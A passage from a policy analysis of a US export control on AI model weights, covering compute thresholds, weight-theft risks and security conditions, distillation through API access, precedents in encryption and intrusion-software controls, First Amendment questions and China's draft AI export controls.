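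But BIS had also argued that models at 10^26 operations would make weapons and cyberattacks significantly easier, and a model does not become less dangerous when someone else builds a larger one. Epoch's best guess is that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to about a tenth each year, so BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold at that rate to cover equally capable models. The operations needed would have fallen by about half during the four months BIS gave companies to comply.

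Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered GPT-5 and most of the 33 models on Epoch's list with unpublished weights, including GPT-4, which was more than two years old. Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 and V4-Pro would still have been below the threshold, and as open-weight models they would have been exempt anyway.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. That would fit the models of 2025 better, but by 2026 it would have covered many ordinary commercial models. Operation counts would have been more useful for deciding which models to test than which to control.

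### Could a license requirement have stopped leaks?

A license requirement constrains only exporters who obey the law and apply for a license. Stealing model weights was already a crime, and 4E091 could have reduced theft only through the security conditions attached to lawful exports.

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights set out five levels of security, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

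| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

China was the main adversary in BIS's argument, and its best hackers belong in the last two rows. RAND thought that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

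The leading developers did not say that they could stop such attackers either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls meant to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The controls were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security at about RAND's second level for models that could significantly help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment about the fifth level when it revised its safety policy.

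Two of the best-known leaks began with a lawful transfer. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 a model from Mistral AI appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models were far below the compute threshold. But an export control could help in cases like these, because the weights leaked through recipients the developer had chosen.

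In other cases, a license requirement would not have affected the attackers. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read employees' discussions, but did not get into the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese companies. He had used his employee access to copy the files in the United States. The public record probably understates such attempts, because victims do not always notice a theft and have little reason to announce one.

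### What the security conditions would have added

RAND had recommended several of the measures in BIS's security conditions, including insider threat programs and tighter control of the interfaces used to access the weights. It had also recommended keeping copies in as few places as possible, but BIS did not limit the number of sites.

The limit on how fast data could leave a facility would probably have been the most useful condition. Take a closed model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at half a byte each, or about 1.4 terabytes. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second (1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second), a thief could copy it in

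(1.4 × 10^12) ÷ (1.25 × 10^8) ≈ 11,000 seconds

or about three hours. BIS's limit would have stretched that to at least six months, giving the operator much longer to notice. Anthropic had adopted a similar limit on outgoing data by May 2025, without any export rule requiring it.

The conditions applied only to weights stored abroad, which greatly reduced their value. Take again the invented case of twenty sites, ten of them in the United States, with a yearly risk of 1 percent each and about 18 percent overall. If BIS's conditions halved the risk at the foreign sites, the total would be

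1 − (0.99^10 × 0.995^10) ≈ 14 percent

Applying the same conditions to all twenty sites would bring it down to about 10 percent. Real sites do not leak independently, since one stolen administrator password might open all of them. This makes the gap in coverage worse, because a thief who could reach the weights through the developer's American offices would not have needed to attack a data center in London.

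The conditions would still have had some value because they would have set a common minimum for foreign sites and required an outsider to check it, whereas the developers' own policies let them judge their own security. Some companies might also have applied the same standard at home to avoid running two systems. None of this would have brought a developer to the level of security RAND thought necessary against a determined state.

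### Could rivals gain the capability without the weights?

BIS did not restrict API access, so even if every copy of the weights had been secure, rivals could still have trained their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic says they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, information from other firms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025.

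Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The objection here is to the false accounts and the breach of Anthropic's terms. Judging 4E091 depends on how much capability a rival can gain by training on another developer's model's answers.

Training on a leading model's answers can probably transfer much of its ability, but not all of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that for a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power, this method would make the gap several times smaller without closing it. Smaller models acquire a narrower range of abilities this way. When DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its R1 model, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics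 competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A developer also needs its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model, because imitation alone seldom teaches a model to handle a wide range of tasks.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced only about 1.2 billion. Anthropic's figures are therefore stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, though DeepSeek could have combined Claude's answers with data from other models.

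BIS's rule on counting another model's operations would probably have missed a campaign like this, because it applied only when the copied data accounted for more than 10 percent of training. Compared with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, the amount MiniMax may have collected is tiny:

(1 × 10^11) ÷ (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 0.3 percent

A developer that trained on the data several times would still be well below 10 percent. BIS wrote its rule for models trained mainly on another model's output, but the valuable answers can be a small addition at the end of training. A Chinese developer that published the resulting weights would have been exempt anyway.

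Restricting API access would not have been an easy remedy. Anthropic already refused to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, a stricter policy than BIS required. The accounts got through because resellers hid who was using them, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. A legal ban would have let the government punish some of those resellers, but someone would still have had to find them. Requiring customer verification might have helped more, but it would have made the models harder for everyone else to use.

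A developer can prevent this kind of copying by not offering its best model to the public. The weights then become much more valuable to a rival, because stealing them is the only shortcut left. A control on weights would therefore have protected a restricted model better than a publicly available one.

### How much would a delay have been worth?

BIS had aimed only to slow the spread of each generation of models, which a control can do even if rivals eventually catch up.

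Secure weights can delay someone who only wants to use a model for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In early 2026 that lag was about four months in general capability, and Epoch AI expects that abilities first seen in leading models will usually be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A rival developer would gain more from stolen weights, because it could study them and build on them directly.

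The American lead may be longer in the more dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, a model that rivaled the American leaders. Axios treats the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3's results were on general benchmarks, and Epoch's October estimate for cyber capabilities, six to seven months, was still within Amodei's range. Half a year is long enough to find and repair many software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

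It is harder to show that the delay would have prevented harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls it conducted with the survey company Ipsos in June and September 2026, before and after K3's release, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. This is only weak evidence against urgency, because a poll of the public would miss most spying and attacks on companies, and three months is a short time for new tools to spread.

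### Did weights and chip controls need each other?

BIS's strongest reply to all three tests is that it had paired 4E091 with chip controls. Efficient methods and copied answers make training cheaper, but a rival still needs chips to use them.

Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage mattered. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Anthropic also argues that chips matter, because a company copying Claude at that scale needs advanced chips to collect its answers and train on them. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its point about training is sound.

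Some chips also reached China despite the chip controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Those chips could run stolen weights as well as train new models.

Stolen weights would have been most useful to a rival with enough chips to run a leading model but too few to train one. Chinese companies were in roughly that position in 2025 and 2026, which supports BIS's decision to control weights alongside chips. But this is a reason to make weights hard to steal, and the part of 4E091 that addressed theft was a set of security conditions that did not apply inside the United States.

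## How does it compare with earlier controls on software and know-how?

The US government required export licenses for things people can send over a network long before BIS listed model weights. The closest precedents, none of which lasted in its original form, are the controls on encryption software in the 1990s, on hacking tools starting in 2013, and on software that trains neural networks to read satellite images, which BIS listed in 2020.

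### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed a license to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a computer testing a billion keys per second could try all of them in

40 bits: 2^40 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1,100 seconds, or 18 minutes

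56 bits: 2^56 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 7.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 2.3 years

Encryption export controls used key length as a numerical threshold, much as 4E091 used 10^26 training operations. Faster computers made the key-length threshold obsolete. At the end of 1996 the government began to allow exports of 56-bit products on certain conditions. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

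The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department refused to let him share the code or the papers freely. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning it required speakers to get permission in advance.

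That December President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which still required a license. Commerce let people export source code printed in a book but not the same code in electronic form, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them there.

Bernstein then challenged the Commerce rules, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules burdened scientific expression by requiring a license before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which means lower courts don't have to follow it. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing,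 and the larger panel never ruled.

Under the January 2000 rules, companies could export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a one-time technical review. Anyone could post source code on a public website without waiting for a reply from the government, as long as they sent it a copy or the web address by the time they posted the code. BIS dropped this notice requirement for most published source code in 2021.

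Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy, and in both cases American companies worried about losing customers to foreign suppliers. But a good programmer can write strong encryption from a published description, so refusing to export American products kept little from a determined buyer. Reproducing a leading model's weights from a paper requires training a model, so a control on unpublished weights had a better chance of denying buyers the capability, at least until a comparable open-weight model appeared.

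BIS could have used the notice rule as a precedent for open-weight models. Developers would have had to report the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but would not have needed approval. However, a notice on the day of publication comes too late to stop a dangerous release, and a longer waiting period would start to look like the licensing system that Bernstein challenged.

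### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on common export control lists for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defenses to take data or run someone else's instructions, to their control list. The Arab Spring uprisings had revealed that Western companies were selling such tools to repressive governments, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to restrict commercial products such as FinFisher, whose maker marketed it to secret police, but not the malware samples and exploits (code or techniques that take advantage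 of software flaws) that security researchers study.

The members therefore left intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. The control on technology caused much of the trouble, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw can count as technology for developing intrusion software, even when a researcher writes it to get the flaw fixed.

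BIS proposed a US version in May 2015. Many security researchers and companies objected, according to Learn Export Compliance, and gave examples of researchers who found flaws in a foreign company's software but could not immediately tell the company. Publication was exempt as usual, so a researcher could have published an exploit without a license but might have needed one to warn the foreign vendor privately. Under 4E091, developers could similarly have published weights freely but not sent them to a bank in India.

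BIS shelved its proposal. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, every other member had by then adopted the entry. The United States returned to Wassenaar to seek a change, and in December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the language on communicating with intrusion software to cover only "command and control". Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, reported that the revision also protected efforts to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The US version took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

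BIS avoided the main drafting problem of the 2013 definition, which covered techniques that thousands of researchers used. Only a few companies held weights that 4E091 covered, which helps explain why so few people protested. A much lower compute threshold would have affected universities and small companies, and might have brought a reaction more like that of 2015.

### Software for analyzing satellite images

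The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled one narrow kind of AI software before it listed weights. In January 2020, its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* required a license to send that software anywhere except Canada. BIS reviewed applications case by case and allowed only one license exception, for the US government.

The entry, 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. The software had to have four features:

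- A graphical interface for picking out objects, such as houses or vehicles, as training examples
- Adjustments to the examples' scale, color and rotation
- The ability to train a network to detect the object
- The ability to find the object in new images by matching its rotated pattern

0D521 covered only programs with a graphical interface, so a program controlled entirely by typed commands fell outside the entry even if it met every other criterion. This made the entry simple to apply but also easy to design around. BIS controlled the program that trained the network, not the resulting weights. The usual exclusion for published software applied, so a developer could avoid the license requirement by releasing the program to the public.

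BIS used the temporary 0Y521 series for this control, which Mayer Brown has also suggested using for model weights. An item in the series reverts to EAR99, the category for unlisted goods, after one year unless BIS moves it to a permanent entry or extends the listing. BIS can extend the listing twice, for a year each time, if the United States has asked a multilateral regime to adopt the control. Any further extension requires the under secretary in charge of BIS to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy.

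The United States submitted a proposal to Wassenaar in the first year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited talks in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS extended the control twice, until 6 January 2023.

The control then appears to have lapsed. In early 2025, the table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave the 2023 expiry date and listed no later amendment. In June 2026, the copy of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still contained the expired entry, next to an epoxy whose listing had expired in November 2016. BIS had left defunct entries in its regulations before it did so with 4E091.

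This control is the closest of the earlier ones to weights in subject matter, but it gives little evidence about how well such a control works. A temporary listing of weights would face the same deadlines, and BIS would have to either get other countries to agree or continue the control alone.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much technical communication as well as political speech. As Vagle wrote in October 2026, it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

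EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It sees software as both a tool and a way to communicate ideas and technical know-how. AI researchers can make the same argument about weights, which they publish so others can study how a model works, test it for dangers and build on it. Most people can't read weights, but courts have protected source code, which most people can't read either.

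TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's answers are protected speech. If so, restricting the weights could burden speech indirectly, much as the tax on ink and paper that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 burdened newspapers. An essay in Lawfare emphasizes that language models are trained on speech, and favors the most demanding judicial review for rules aimed at them.

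The best argument against protecting weights as speech is that they differ from the source code in Bernstein's case. As an earlier Lawfare essay explains, the district court relied on the fact that people write source code in a language that other people can read. Nobody writes weights, and reading them would teach a person almost nothing about the information they encode. Developers usually send weights for a computer to run, rather than to communicate with the recipient. Even the withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion did not protect all software.

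Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's answers are not speech because the model has no intentions, and that users therefore have no First Amendment right to receive them. But a court could agree with them about outputs and still protect a researcher who publishes weights to share a scientific result.

Whether sharing weights counts as speech probably depends on the transfer. A research group that posts weights for everyone to study has a fairly strong claim to be communicating, while a company that copies weights to its own servers in London, or sells them to a bank under a confidential contract, has a weak one. The exemption for published weights, whatever BIS's policy reasons for it, therefore protected the control from its most serious constitutional challenge.

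Courts have not settled how to treat files that are mainly useful for what they do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court from the one in Bernstein's case held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. In 2013, the State Department ordered the group Defense Distributed to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic gun, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The group sued in 2015. An appeals court declined to suspend the order, citing national security, but did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018.

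### What a licensing system would need

If courts did treat weights as speech, the government could still license some transfers, though much would depend on how closely the courts examined the rule. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to rules based on what someone says, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would protect that interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to many rules that affect speech only incidentally, requires an important interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

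A new control based on a model's abilities, such as giving useful advice on making a pathogen, would fit the danger better than a compute threshold. But a court might see it as regulating the content of the model's answers and apply strict scrutiny. A compute threshold doesn't depend on content, so it would be easier to defend as a neutral rule. The government would still have to explain why the threshold identifies dangerous models, and BIS offered little evidence that 10^26 operations did.

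A requirement to get a license before publishing would also need the procedural safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the material is unprotected. Fletcher's opinion adds that the rules must limit officials' discretion by stating when they can refuse a license.

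4E091 would have met only part of that standard if BIS had applied it to publication. Its threshold was objective, but the presumption of denial let officials refuse almost any application that did not persuade them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts licensing decisions from the usual form of judicial review, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. These defects matter much less for private commercial transfers, where a court might find no protected speech.

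A narrower system would have a better chance in court. It could leave publication unrestricted, or require only advance notice. Private transfers of weights could still require a license, with published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right to appeal to a court. This would answer most of the objections in Fletcher's opinion, but the government could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous model.

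### One country's list or a shared one

Wassenaar's general notes exclude technology and software "in the public domain" from its dual-use lists. As in US export law, material qualifies if people are free to pass it on, and copyright restrictions alone do not disqualify it. Meta could therefore keep the copyright in a Llama model and still put the weights in the public domain for export purposes.

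If Wassenaar listed weights without changing those notes, the listing would probably exclude most open-weight models, as the BIS rule did. Members may control more than the lists require, and the United States did so with published encryption source code. But a shared list would not by itself end the difference in treatment between published weights and sold ones.

A shared entry would have helped more with the complaint that Washington was regulating other countries' models. Under 4E091, a French developer using American chips needed US permission to send its weights to a Brazilian company. With a shared entry, the French government would have licensed the transfer under French law, and the United States would have had less reason to use its foreign direct product rule. All 18 partner countries except Taiwan are Wassenaar members.

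But the shared list is hard to change because every member, including Russia, must agree. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that the European Union and a growing number of states adopted controls on those items without waiting for Wassenaar. Members still updated their lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but no multilateral regime is publicly known to have listed model weights by late 2026.

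China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A diplomatic source told The Star (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026) that it had never applied, and existing members such as the United States and Japan might oppose its admission. A Wassenaar entry for weights would therefore not bind China, which produces most of the leading open-weight models. Like-minded countries could agree on a common entry outside Wassenaar to avoid the Russian veto, but that would not bind China either.

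### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部, 2026). They took comments until 15 November. The draft appears to be the only published proposal by a government outside the US that would cover the weights of leading models in general.

A large model's core technology would need an export license if the model met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese magazine:

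- Training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

This description does not single out weights, but the draft covers installing a model on a customer's servers abroad, which requires sending the weights. China would also restrict exports of models, regardless of size, that are trained on "important data" and prohibit exports of those trained on "core data", two categories in its data security law.

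The first condition uses the same number as 4E091, and the other two would cover models that an operation count misses. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below both numerical thresholds, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten. A ranking also changes as better models appear, so officials would not have to keep revising it. But a model could drop out of the top ten, and possibly out of the control, once ten better models existed, even if it was still just as dangerous. Developers would also need to know which ranking counts.

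Xinhua's 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported how the commerce ministry would treat different ways of offering a restricted model abroad. The table compares this with 4E091:

| What the developer does | 4E091, if enforced | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API | No license | No license |
| Copies closed weights to its own servers abroad | License exception for eligible companies, with security conditions | Automatic license available |
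| Installs closed weights on a foreign customer's servers | License exception for eligible customers, otherwise presumption of denial | License |
| Publishes new weights | No license | Automatic license |
| Shares weights that are already public | No license | No license |

The largest difference, shown in the fourth row, is that a Chinese developer would have to apply before publishing a restricted model, even though the ministry says it would grant the license almost immediately. The Chinese government would learn of each major release in advance, which US officials had no way to ensure under 4E091. It could also make approval less automatic later without creating a new system. In the United States, that step would raise the free-speech problems that ended the old encryption rules.

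玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, contrasts the draft with the American practice of sorting countries by how much the US trusts them. The draft's thresholds do not depend on the buyer's country. But the commerce ministry promised easier treatment for exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination would still matter in some cases.

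China's concerns also extend beyond weights. 荣 links the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to 玉渊谭天.
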